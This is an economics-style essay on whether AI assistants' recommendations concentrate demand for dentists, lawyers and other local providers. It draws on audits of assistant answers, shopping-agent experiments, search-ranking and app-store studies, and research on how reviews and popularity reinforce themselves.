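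Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. A single algorithm loses the benefit of many independent judgments, and it tends to keep choosing familiar candidates over unknown ones, which would hurt a new dental practice. Combining several algorithms could solve this in theory, but it is unclear whether that is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses another hiring model and finds a limit to how much overall quality a market can lose, and the risk does not seem grave.

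### Changing lists, same dentists

Assistants can agree in three senses: one assistant can give the same answer each time, different assistants can give the same answer, or the answers can name the same few providers when added up over all users. Only the third determines how concentrated demand becomes. Anyone who asks an assistant the same question twice will probably get different names, but this is weak evidence against concentration because it tests only the first sense.

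Suppose a town has 200 dentists, and an assistant always recommends three drawn at random from the same eight. There are 56 possible lists, so two patients have less than a 2% chance of getting the same one and about a one-in-six chance of getting lists with no name in common. But every patient who follows the advice goes to one of those eight dentists, who are 4% of the town's total.

If 30% of new patients ask this assistant and the rest spread themselves evenly, each of the eight dentists it names gets 4.1% of all new patients instead of 0.5%. Each of the other 192 loses 30% of its new patients. The HHI for new patients rises only from 50 to 158, a level competition authorities would regard as very low.

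Assistants rarely give the same list of recommendations twice when asked the same question. In late 2025, Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking AI answers, had volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search features, 60 to 100 times each. The questions covered cancer hospitals, marketing consultants, headphones and knives, among other things. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google each returned the same list less than once in 100 tries.

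Fishkin and O'Donnell asked 142 people to write their own question for AI assistants about headphones for a relative who travels. Hardly any two questions were alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

Pitenin found a similar pattern among cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali. When the same assistant answered the same question twice, the overlap (the names on both lists divided by the names on either) averaged 45% for Gemini, 40% for Perplexity, 29% for ChatGPT and 22% for Claude. The overlap in the dental example averages 26%, within the same range. If the assistant picked its three names at random from all 200 dentists, the overlap would be about 1%. An overlap of 22% to 45% is therefore what one would expect from an assistant that repeatedly picks from a small pool, even though it looks unreliable to a single user.

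Rewording the question changed the answers further, especially for Perplexity, whose overlap fell from 40% to 19%. Waiting two weeks made no difference beyond the usual variation. Individual answers vary randomly, but a venue's overall chance of appearing stays fairly steady.

In the Bali total, the most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received only 1.9% of the 9,791 recommendations, and the top five together received 7.7%. The top 25, about half a percent of the market, received 28.5%. Many venues each received a fairly small share, while a large majority received no recommendations. These numbers pool two areas and eight kinds of customer, from backpackers to business hosts, and pooling different questions always makes the total look more even than the answers to a typical single question.

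### Shopping agents and their favourites

In one kind of experiment, the assistant makes the purchase itself, so researchers can count sales directly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop, ACES, where each page shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. They told the model to buy one that would suit a typical person. They ran this 1,000 times for each of eight types of product, shuffling the positions each time, and counted how often each product sold.

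With eight products to choose from, models with no preferences would have picked each one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. These models are far behind today's, so their favourites no longer matter much, but the experiment shows that a model can concentrate demand heavily even when it is shown every option.

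Models also differed in how they responded to position. The estimates by Allouah and colleagues imply the following chances for eight identical products.

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

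Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect. Nor did replacing the web page with a plain text list.

If a directory sent the same page of dentists to these three models, each would favour a different position on the page, which would spread patients out. But a real directory doesn't keep reshuffling its listings. If the order stays the same, the same dentist is always in the position a given model favours, so all the users of that assistant lean towards that dentist.

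Badges pushed the models towards the same choice. When the shop gave an "Overall Pick" label to a product that would otherwise be chosen 10% of the time, Claude chose it 24% of the time, GPT-4.1 20% and Gemini 43%. A directory that awards a badge to one dentist could therefore lead assistants that otherwise disagree to recommend that dentist. Sellers also have some influence. When another AI rewrote one product's description using only true features, the product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, though in three quarters of cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

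While Allouah and colleagues were doing this work, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When they ran the shop again with the same products, one Fitbit watch lost 25 points of market share, a Kenmore product lost 26, and the bestselling office lamp and toilet paper both changed. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, and the release favoured the top. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed between August and September.

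Allouah and colleagues liken such updates to demand shocks, sudden changes in what people buy that have nothing to do with the product. A dental practice that hires a hygienist because an assistant keeps recommending it could lose those recommendations after an update. In the long run, though, updates may reduce concentration. Most patients stay with their dentist for years, so if the recommended practices change every year, each year's new patients go to different practices and patients end up spread more evenly. This happens only if updates change which practices are recommended, and a practice with thousands of reviews will probably remain visible to the next model.

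The mock shop leaves out the search stage, where most real providers disappear, and its products never run out.

### Do assistants agree on lawyers?

CLM Sequoia's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Google AI Mode Rarely Recommend the Same Law Firms* compares the three assistants on 3,200 questions, covering 32 areas of legal practice in 100 US cities. It comes from Custom Legal Marketing, a company that sells marketing to law firms. In July 2026 its researchers asked each assistant every question once, such as a request to recommend a personal injury lawyer in Orlando, and recorded the websites the answers cited. The assistants cited 19,692 law firms in total, but all three cited only 578 of them (2.9%).

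Agreement on individual questions was also low. The table covers the 2,566 questions for which all three assistants cited at least one firm.

| Assistants | Average overlap | No firm in common | Same firm cited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 8.6% | 59.2% | 8.8% |
| ChatGPT and Google AI Mode | 5.7% | 46.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude and Google AI Mode | 2.8% | 70.6% | 2.7% |

The company has an interest in this result, because a law firm that needs separate work for each assistant will buy more marketing. It also reads too much into the result by suggesting that a firm ChatGPT recommends is no more likely than a randomly chosen firm to appear in Google's answer. If ChatGPT picked five firms at random from a city's 200, and Google picked fifteen, the overlap would average about 2%, but the actual overlap was nearly three times that.

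The researchers asked each question only once, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between answers, as the company acknowledges. In Bali, even one assistant's own answers overlapped by less than half. But the overlap among law firms is so small that much of the disagreement is probably real. A cited website is also not quite a recommendation, since a client may read only the names in the answer.

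The three assistants relied on different directories, which could explain much of their disagreement. Claude cited the lawyer directory Avvo in 87% of its answers, while Google's AI Mode cited it in 5%. AI Mode cited Super Lawyers, another directory, in 63% of its answers, and Claude cited it in none. The disagreement could therefore shrink quickly if the assistants' developers signed deals with the same directory.

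Agreement among the assistants varied with the type of legal work. All three cited at least one firm in common for 45% of the questions about corporate lawyers, 32% of those about car accidents, and none of those about estate planning. Injury firms advertise heavily, which may make a few of them prominent enough for every assistant to find.

Citations look fairly dispersed overall. The 578 firms that all three assistants cited received 18% of all law firm citations, and the most cited firm received only about 0.5%. The figures work out to roughly 290 cited firms per city across all practice areas. But the researchers didn't count the firms in each city, so the study can't show how many the assistants left out.

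The Bali data allow a better test, because Pitenin compared the 20 venues each assistant recommended most often across all its answers. Any two of the four assistants shared between 10 and 14 of their top 20, and eight venues were in all four lists. In a market of 4,776 venues, two lists drawn at random would rarely share even one. Assistants can therefore seem to disagree in any one answer while recommending largely the same providers overall. A law firm study can't rule this out if it counts shared names from only one answer per assistant to each question.

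An independent academic audit of professionals, by Ibrahim and Zaki, shows that one assistant can name the same firms repeatedly, though it didn't compare how far different assistants overlap. When the commercial model named advisory firms from memory, the share with a misconduct disclosure was 18.3% counting every mention, but 9.0% counting each firm once. The model was thus repeatedly naming a small set of large firms with disciplinary records. With web search, the two figures were 1.7% and 2.4%, so there was much less of this repetition. The audit may understate how much the model favors the biggest firms, because it dropped any name that matched several entries in the official register, which removed very large firms such as Morgan Stanley.

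### Hospitals, chains and independents

If assistants tend to recommend hospitals and chains, demand could concentrate even when the names vary. A hospital system may employ several hundred doctors. If an assistant names a different one of them each time, its recommendations look dispersed when counted by doctor but highly concentrated when counted by employer.

Most of the evidence that assistants favour hospitals comes from Halcy, the marketing company behind the MGMA article. Its customers have the most reason to worry about the finding. In *Why ChatGPT favors hospitals over independent practices* (Woo, 2026), Halcy's founder reports that hospital staff pages made up 27.5% of the sources GPT-5.5 cited when answering patients' questions. Practices' own websites made up 23%, but a few large groups accounted for most of that. National directories, which many practices pay for, supplied only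 8.3%.

Woo also reports that hospitals made up most of the names given for nearly every kind of question. That count includes both the hospitals and their doctors. In the MGMA article, hospital-affiliated doctors were the largest group for only four of nine kinds of question, so the result depends a good deal on whether the hospitals themselves are counted.

Hospital doctors' advantage also varies by specialty and city. In cardiology and orthopaedics, hospital doctors had about a third of the cited sources and independents less than a tenth, while in dermatology and plastic surgery independents had most of them. The independents' share was about 7% in Boston and over 20% in Charlotte, North Carolina. These differences may reflect where doctors work. If hospitals employ most of Boston's cardiologists, an assistant that picked cardiologists at random would name mostly hospital doctors. Woo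 doesn't compare each group's share of recommendations with its share of doctors, so the figures don't show favouritism.

There is better evidence that assistants can favour smaller firms. With web search, most of the advisory firms named in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit were small and local. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) studied the restaurant recommendations of five models in 304 US neighbourhoods. In a simulation where people widely followed those recommendations, visits and revenue moved from chains and fast food to independent and full-service restaurants. A simulation can't show that people would follow the advice, and an independent restaurant may still be famous.

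According to *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), models spread their recommendations among ten leading consulting brands more evenly than the firms' size alone would predict. The Gini index was 0.23 for recommendations and 0.45 for firm size, where 0 means that all firms are equal and values near 1 mean that one firm has nearly everything. But the comparison covers only those ten well-known brands, so it leaves out the small firms that models may never mention.

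The most likely explanation for these differences is that assistants favour the providers described in most detail online. That helps doctors who have a page on a hospital's website, but it also helps independent restaurants, because food writers mostly ignore chains. If so, the bias in each profession would depend on who writes about it.

### When disagreement protects small providers

Assistants that recommend different providers spread demand only if clients use different assistants. Suppose people in the town of 200 dentists use three assistants, each of which draws its shortlists from eight dentists. The table shows how recommendations divide when all three draw from the same eight, and when each has eight of its own.

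| Dentists on the lists | How patients divide among assistants | Dentists recommended | Share of the most recommended eight | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same eight | Any way | 8 | 100% | 1,250 |
| A different eight each | Evenly | 24 | 33% | 417 |
| A different eight each | 80%, 10%, 10% | 24 | 80% | 825 |

When the assistants' lists don't overlap, the HHI of recommendations is 1,250 multiplied by the sum of the assistants' squared market shares. If one assistant has 80% of users, the HHI is therefore still most of what it would be if everyone used that assistant, even though its two rivals recommend different providers. If it has 95%, the rivals' different lists have little effect on the HHI.

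Google is an obvious candidate to concentrate demand, since most US adults already read its AI summaries. But its two AI search features cite different sources 87% of the time for the same question, according to figures from the software company Ahrefs reported by Search Engine Journal. Concentration depends on how many clients rely on the same answers, which may be fewer than rely on the same company.

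Rival assistants can also name the same providers if they read the same directory. In the physician experiment by Gillani and Baig, every model saw the same profiles, and ratings and price largely determined the choice. Three assistants that fetched the same ten dentists from the same directory would probably agree much more often than today's assistants do about lawyers. In that case, it would hardly matter how many patients used each assistant.

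Even in the best case, disagreement between assistants protects only some small providers. Three assistants with separate lists recommend 24 dentists instead of eight, but the other 176 still get no recommendations. In Bali, even among places with at least 50 ratings, four assistants that often gave different answers missed 72.6%. Disagreement helps practices that are visible enough for one assistant to find, but those with few reviews and a thin website usually aren't on any list.

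## What search rankings and app stores show about concentration

Audits of assistants record which names come up, but not which providers clients then choose. Search engines, shopping sites and app stores have ranked sellers for much longer, and researchers can see both their rankings and the sales. They shifted a great deal of demand to whatever they placed at the top. It is less clear whether they made whole markets more concentrated, which depends largely on how people chose before.

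### Why click counts overstate the value of first place

The first result on a page usually gets the most clicks, but only partly because of its position. A search engine tries to put the best match first, and the best match would get more clicks than its rivals wherever it appeared on the page.

Suppose a search for dentists sends 300 of every 1,000 clicks to the first practice on the list and 50 to the fifth. If the site moved the first practice to fifth place, that practice might still get 120 clicks because it is nearby and well reviewed. Position would then account for 180 of the 250 clicks between the two practices, and the practice itself for the other 70. Anyone who looked only at the original list would credit all 250 to position.

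The same problem affects the best-known figures on recommendations. In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, a review of the economic research, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) quote a 2013 estimate that about 75% of what people watched on Netflix and 35% of the pages they visited on Amazon came from the companies' own suggestions. They point out that people would have chosen some of those films and products without a suggestion.

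Measuring the position effect properly requires changing the order of the list for reasons unrelated to quality. The cleanest way is to shuffle it.

### Expedia's shuffled hotels

In 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some people hotels in its usual order, with the best matches first, and showed others hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of which had results in random order.

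The table compares each part of the shuffled list with position 21 and below, in percentage points.

| Position on the list | Extra chance of a click | Extra chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6 to 10 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11 to 15 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16 to 20 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The average hotel got a click in only about 4% of these searches, so a gain of 6 percentage points is large. It implies that people clicked on a hotel in the top five more than three times as often as on one near the bottom. But once people had opened a hotel's page, its place on the list had no detectable effect on whether they booked, since none of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Hotels near the top seem to have sold more rooms only because more people looked at them.

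In Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click. This is better explained by Expedia having put the hotels people wanted to book at the top than by a high position persuading people to buy.

People might click near the top because they expect better hotels there, or because looking further down takes effort. Ursu could separate these explanations because Expedia often inserted an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel at fixed positions. The advertisement pushed the hotels beneath it down one place without changing their order, so it gave people no reason to think less of them. Those hotels still got fewer clicks, which suggests that the effort of looking further down matters.

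Ursu first estimated the average cost of looking one place further down the list at $2.64, for rooms that averaged $160 a night, then lowered it to $1.92 in the published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018). Earlier estimates, made without random ordering, were as high as $35.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a larger than normal share of those that ended in a booking. The data therefore leaves out people who looked at a shuffled list and clicked nothing. This makes it unsafe to compare the size of the effects between shuffled lists and lists in Expedia's usual order, but it should not distort comparisons between positions within the shuffled lists.

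Research on Amazon points the same way. One team, whose work Calvano and colleagues review, used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw and chose. Shoppers seldom looked past the first couple of results. In a later study, the team removed some products from the results and moved lower-ranked ones up. The promoted products sold at least as well as the removed ones would have. For everyday goods, then, much of the demand goes to whichever products rank near the top.

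A high ranking may also help weaker sellers most. In the randomized hotel experiments reported in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, hotels with lower customer ratings were more likely to benefit from appearing at the top of the screen. Page layout also affects where people click. *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016) found that when Google placed its own Flight Search service prominently on some results pages, clicks on paid advertisements rose by more than half and clicks on ordinary listings fell by about the same number.

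People's tendency to choose top-listed results concentrates demand when the same sellers hold the top places for everybody. In Expedia's shuffled lists, people strongly favoured the top, but every hotel had the same chance of being there, so this tendency did not by itself concentrate demand.

### What a place in the app charts is worth

App stores are closer to that case, because everyone who opens a bestseller chart sees the same apps in the same order. The charts mattered in the stores' early years. In one survey of Android users, 58% said they found new apps by general browsing in the store, and 25% by checking lists of top-rated or most popular apps (Ershov 2021, *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets*).

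Carare (2012), in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, used daily data on the 100 bestselling apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how an app's rank today affects demand for it tomorrow. People were willing to pay about $4.50 more for the top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. For comparison, the average paid app on Google Play cost $3.30 a few years later. The premium fell steeply over the first few ranks but remained economically significant down to about fiftieth place.

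This is far more than the $1.92 that a place on Expedia's list was worth, but Carare's figure is the value of going from no rank to first, and Ursu's is the cost of moving down one place. Shoppers can also see from a chart what others have bought, which they can't see from a shuffled list of hotels. And nobody randomized the charts, so other causes of an app's rise, such as a television campaign, could inflate Carare's estimate. Still, some developers valued a rank enough to pay people to download their apps.

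Editors' picks have had even larger effects. After Apple redesigned its store in 2017 to give prominent space to apps chosen by its staff, downloads rose by 1,747% for the average featured app and by 792% for games, according to Apptopia data reported by the Apple news site Cult of Mac. Apple may have picked some apps that were already gaining downloads, but being featured probably explains most of an eighteenfold increase.

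### How unequal app stores are

In the first half of 2022, the top 1% of app publishers took 91% of revenue and 79% of downloads worldwide across Apple's and Google's stores, according to the data company Sensor Tower (Cruz, 2022, *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers*). Among games, the top 1% took 93% of revenue.

More recent data cover narrower groups of apps and come from companies that sell services to developers. Adapty's *State of Onboarding 2026* reports that the top 10% of apps received 94.5% of subscription revenue, up from 92.7% in 2023. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* reports that a year after launch, the typical subscription app earns about $72 a month, while apps in the top 10% earn at least $2,500. The market data firm AppMagic estimates that only about 10% of the more than 1.4 million apps released in 2025 attracted users' attention.

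It is not clear whether inequality is rising or falling. By Cruz's figures, the top 1% of publishers lost share between 2019 and 2022, while Adapty's show the top 10% of apps gaining share since 2023. But the top 10%'s share can rise just because new apps enter the market. If there are 100 apps on sale and 100 more arrive that earn nothing, the top 10% grows from ten apps to twenty, and its share of revenue rises even though no customer has changed apps. Adapty counted 31% more new apps in 2025 than in 2024, so new apps could account for some of the increase.

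These figures are also a poor guide to the kind of concentration that matters for dentists. The top 1% of game publishers in 2022 consisted of 460 companies. The ten highest-earning mobile games took in $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026). All mobile games together earned $81.8 billion in 2025, or about $20 billion a quarter, according to GamesBeat's *Apps beat games in mobile spend for the first time*. The top ten games therefore have roughly 19% of the market, and the leader, *Honor of Kings*, has less than 3%. No other game can earn more than the tenth, so the HHI across games must be below 200, compared with 1,000 for ten dentists with equal market shares.

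The game market is extremely unequal, with thousands of games that hardly anyone plays, but a player still has hundreds of successful ones to choose from. The dentists in a small town could all have equal market shares, and patients there could still have far fewer alternatives.

### What happened when the stores rearranged their shelves

In March 2014 Google Play split its six game categories into eighteen. Card games and casino games got separate categories, and music games got a category for the first time. Google did not change the categories for other apps, so Ershov could compare games with other apps before and after the split.

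Downloads of games rose relative to other apps, and games that had lacked a section gained more than those that already had one, such as racing games. Where Google split an existing category, the smaller half gained more. For example, casino games gained more than card games because there were fewer of them, so each now competed with fewer others for the visible places in its section.

Developers responded by making more games, and the number on sale grew by about 34%, according to the American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), which summarizes the published version of the study. But new games crowd the same lists and make each other harder to find. American users would have gained nearly $70 million a year from the change, but crowding took away almost half of that. An earlier draft of the study, *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry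 and Quality* (Ershov, 2018), found that most of the additional games were niche products and that the quality of new games fell.

Apple's September 2017 redesign of the App Store gave more space to editors' picks. The old design emphasized lists of the most popular apps, which rarely changed, according to Cult of Mac's *Developers enjoy a huge boost from iOS 11's App Store redesign*. Fortune (2017) reported that developers complained people could hardly find an app without knowing its name. In the test version of the new design, Apple also removed the chart of the highest-earning apps, as Mobile Dev Memo's *What happens to the App Store Intelligence industry with no Grossing chart?* noted at the time.

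Featured apps gained a lot, but Apptopia's chief operating officer complained that Apple was favouring big apps. If so, the redesign would have replaced one set of favourites with a similar one. Overall, concentration seems to have changed little. In early 2016 the top 1% of publishers that earned any money took 94% of revenue in the American App Store (Nelson, 2016, *94% of U.S. App Store Revenue Comes From the Top 1%*). The 91% for 2022 covers both stores worldwide, so the comparison is rough, but any decline was small.

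Splitting the categories therefore spread downloads more than Apple's editors seem to have. Google's split added more lists, each with its own top places. Apple still had few featured spots, although the apps in them changed more often.

### The case that better search spreads demand

Many economists expected the internet to reduce concentration. A shop with limited shelf space stocks bestsellers, and customers who find searching tiresome buy what is in front of them. Online, shelf space is unlimited and searching is easy, so people can find obscure products that suit them. Demand would then move to the "long tail", the many products that each sell a little.

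*Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester, 2011) compared sales at a retailer that sold the same clothes at the same prices through a printed catalogue and a website. Website sales were less concentrated on bestsellers, and wider selection could not be the reason because both channels sold the same products. Customers who used the site's search and recommendation tools also bought more niche items, though they may have had unusual tastes to begin with.

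Personalized rankings can have a similar effect. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyses an experiment in which an online retailer randomly showed shoppers either a ranking based on their own behaviour or a standard ranking based on bestsellers. Shoppers with the personalized ranking looked at more products, bought more, and spread their purchases more widely. They were better off even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to its own profits.

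Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with many buyers of varied tastes, such as people looking for a travel guide to California, and trained a standard recommendation algorithm on a limited set of ratings. The algorithm suggested one product to each buyer, who could take it or keep searching. Buyers ended up as much as 6% better off than if they had searched alone, and some found products they would otherwise have missed. But the market became much more concentrated, with a few products becoming "superstars". Most of this increase happened even when the algorithm did not learn from ratings that its own recommendations had produced. When it did, concentration rose further, but by less.

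The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. The retailer's experiment compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller list shown to everyone, which concentrates purchases heavily. The simulation compared recommendations with people searching alone and inspecting products in random order, which spreads purchases about as widely as possible. A system whose concentration falls between the two will reduce concentration relative to the first baseline and increase it relative to the second.

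The effect of assistants on professional services therefore depends on what they replace. If new patients in the ten-dentist town used to ask friends, and the friends' recommendations were spread evenly across the dentists, the HHI of new patients was 1,000. If new patients instead split evenly among the top three search results, it was 3,333. An assistant that led to an HHI of 2,000 would double concentration in the first case and cut it by 40% in the second.

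In the Local Impact survey, similar shares of people who had hired a lawyer first found the firm through Google and through a personal referral. Demand from people who switch from Google to an assistant may well become less concentrated, since in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit heavily reviewed restaurants dominated Google Maps' results even more than they dominated the commercial model's. Demand from people who would otherwise have asked a friend will probably become more concentrated. The overall effect therefore depends a good deal on which group moves to assistants faster, which the client surveys don't measure.

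### More variety for each person, less for the market

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that a recommendation system can lead every customer to a wider range of products while sales as a whole become more concentrated. The system introduces each person to something new, but that tends to be the same thing for everyone, because systems that learn from past sales and ratings can't recommend products that have hardly any.

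Suppose there are 50 authors and 100 readers, who each buy two books a year. At first, each reader buys both books by one favourite author, and each author is the favourite of two readers. Each author has 2% of sales, and the HHI is 50 × 2², or 200. Then a bookshop starts recommending one author, Smith, to everybody, and each reader buys one book by their old favourite and one by Smith.

Nearly every reader now reads two authors instead of one. Smith sells 102 of the 200 books, one to each of the 100 readers and a second to each of Smith's two loyal readers, while each of the other 49 authors sells two. Smith's share is 51%, the others have 1% each, and the HHI is 51² + 49, or 2,650. Readers who call the recommendations a source of variety are right, but the HHI is also about thirteen times as high as before.

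Most people have only one dentist, so variety in professional services means how many providers a client considers. Suppose that each patient in the ten-dentist town at first knows only of a friend's dentist and goes there, which again gives an HHI of 1,000. Then every patient also asks an assistant, which always names the same two dentists, and is equally likely to choose any of the names they have heard.

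Eight in ten patients now compare three dentists. The rest compare two, because their friend's dentist is one of the assistant's pair. Each dentist in the pair gets 36.7% of the patients, and each of the other eight gets 3.3%. The HHI rises to 2,778, although every patient has more dentists to choose from than before.

Clients' satisfaction is a poor guide to concentration. A patient who had heard of one dentist and now has three names will reasonably feel that the assistant has widened the choice. Only someone who compared patients' lists would notice that they all had the same names.

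### How far the lessons apply to professionals

The main difference between apps and professional services is that apps can be copied. A developer can supply a game to another million people in nearly any country at almost no cost, so the top apps can meet almost any level of demand. Even if an assistant always recommended the same dentist, demand could not become as concentrated as it is in app stores, because that dentist would run out of appointments long before treating 91% of the town. Online legal and financial services are closer to apps, especially where software does part of the work.

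Hotels are local and can fill up, so they resemble dentists more than apps do. That makes the Expedia study the best guide to how clients may respond to a list, but an assistant's shortlist is much shorter than Expedia's. By a rough calculation from Ursu's estimates, more than 40% of the clicks in shuffled lists went to hotels below tenth place. A client given three names can't scroll down to other options. The loss is smaller than the 40% figure suggests, because shuffling had put good hotels far down the list, which gave people a reason to keep scrolling. On Amazon, where the order is more useful, shoppers rarely looked past the first few results.

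On Expedia, a hotel's position in the results stopped mattering once someone had opened its page, which had photographs and reviews to go by. With professionals, position may keep mattering after that point, because a client who can't judge a surgeon's skill from a profile may rely on the assistant having put that name first. No experiment has tested this with real clients. If it is right, position would affect both which surgeons clients look at and which they choose, so its effect would be larger than it was for hotels.

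A client can also tell an assistant about a bad back, a tight budget or a wish to be treated in Portuguese, while a chart of popular apps is the same for everyone. App stores are moving toward tailored recommendations too. Google Play now tries to match apps to what people want to achieve, according to RevenueCat's *Google Play's AI revamp*.

How much personalization spreads demand depends on whether clients want different things. Demand for clothes can spread across a long tail of products because people disagree about what looks nice, so better search leads them to different dresses. Nearly everyone who needs a root canal wants a competent dentist nearby who takes their insurance. If patients agree about who is best, better search sends them all to the same dentist. Personalization should therefore spread demand more for therapists or divorce lawyers, where people care about temperament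 and approach, than for dentists or cataract surgeons.

Google's eighteen game categories suggest another way for demand to spread. Each new category created a new set of top places, and the games with the fewest rivals in their category gained most. Something similar should happen when clients ask narrower questions. A request for a dentist who is good with frightened children will often bring up a practice that would never make a list of the town's best dentists. A client who asks only for a good dentist nearby will get much the same names as everyone else who asks that, because the assistant has only the location to go on.

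## How ratings reinforce themselves, and when they stop

When an assistant gives many clients the same few names, it can create a feedback loop. Some of those clients book with a practice it named, and some of them leave reviews. The practice then becomes easier to find in a search and its average rating is based on more opinions, so the assistant has better grounds for naming it again.

If an assistant sends a practice 200 extra patients a year and one in ten leaves a review, the practice will have 20 more reviews than its rivals after a year. That is a big lead if every practice in town started with 30 reviews, but a trivial one if they all started with 900.

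Three mechanisms can drive the loop, and they lose force at different points. The first is information: more reviews make an average more reliable, so a careful assistant will give it more weight, but each extra review adds less than the one before. The second is herding, in which reviewers who see high scores give higher scores themselves, so the rating rises although the service hasn't changed. The third is visibility, because practices with many reviews appear higher in directories and more often on the pages that assistants read. In Pitenin's Bali study, review counts, but not ratings, predicted which places assistants named. Visibility has no obvious ceiling, because 2,000 reviews still look more impressive than 1,000.

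### What the first hundred reviews are worth

A 5.0 average from three reviews is weaker evidence than a 4.7 from 300. One common way to allow for this is to add a fixed number of imaginary, ordinary reviews to each provider's real ones. With 20 imaginary reviews of 4.3 stars each, the formula is:

adjusted rating = (20 × 4.3 + sum of scores) / (20 + number of reviews)

Suppose two dentists' patient scores would both average 4.6 in the long run. One dentist has 400 reviews, so the adjusted rating is (86 + 1,840) / 420, or 4.59. The other is new and has five reviews, so the adjusted rating is (86 + 23) / 25, or 4.36.

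| Reviews, all averaging 4.6 | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 4.36 |
| 20 | 4.45 |
| 100 | 4.55 |
| 400 | 4.59 |
| 800 | 4.59 |

An assistant that ranked by this number would pick the established dentist every time, although the two are equally good. Another dentist with 400 reviews could average as little as 4.37 and rank above the newcomer. Even five perfect scores would lift the newcomer only to 4.44.

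After 100 reviews the gap has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.04, and another 400 reviews for the established dentist would widen it by less than 0.01. A newcomer who is better than the established dentist will overtake them. This takes 51 reviews if patients would rate the newcomer 4.7 on average, 27 at 4.8, and 19 at 4.9.

So the information mechanism protects established providers only until a newcomer has had a fair number of clients, but those clients are hard to get. Suppose 70% of new patients choose without an assistant, and 200 of them a year go to a new dentist. If one in ten leaves a review, the dentist has 100 reviews after five years. If only 10% of new patients chose without an assistant, the same dentist would get about 29 patients a year that way and need 35 years to reach 100 reviews. As more people ask assistants, the favourites gain clients, and everyone else also gets fewer of the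 reviews that would let them catch up.

### Who pays for the first try

A new provider struggles to be chosen before it has any reviews, a difficulty economists call cold start. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested how much this matters by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and then giving them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. Because the selection was random, the workers hired were on average no better than those who weren't. Yet being hired substantially improved their later employment, as did getting a more detailed evaluation.

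Pallais's explanation is that the first employer to hire a beginner takes a risk, while later employers can read the resulting evaluation without taking that risk. Each employer therefore prefers that another go first, and employers as a group hire too few beginners. A beginner could solve this problem by accepting pay low enough to compensate the first employer for the risk.

A new lawyer can do this by charging a low fee for the first case, but a new dentist often can't, because a lower fee usually matters little to an insured patient. The stakes are also higher than in an online job marketplace, so people will probably be less willing to be a surgeon's third patient than a typist's third client. Directories could shorten the wait by reserving some places for new practices.

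### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

If ratings affected demand only by informing clients, the same providers would come out ahead however the market started, as long as every provider got enough clients to be rated accurately. But visibility could let providers who got ahead by chance stay ahead. Researchers can't tell which happened in an ordinary market, because they can observe only one history.

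*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which the same songs competed for downloads in eight separate groups of similar listeners. On a website called MusicLab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the other participants at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

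The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, each person saw the songs in a random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. Outcomes were also harder to predict, as a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger when songs were listed in order of popularity. The two experiments had different participants (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), so the comparison between them is rougher than the comparisons within each.

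Quality still had some effect. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw no download counts. The best songs by that measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for songs in between almost any result was possible.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment in another music market, with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters turned the popularity ranking upside down. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted ranking did not last across the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

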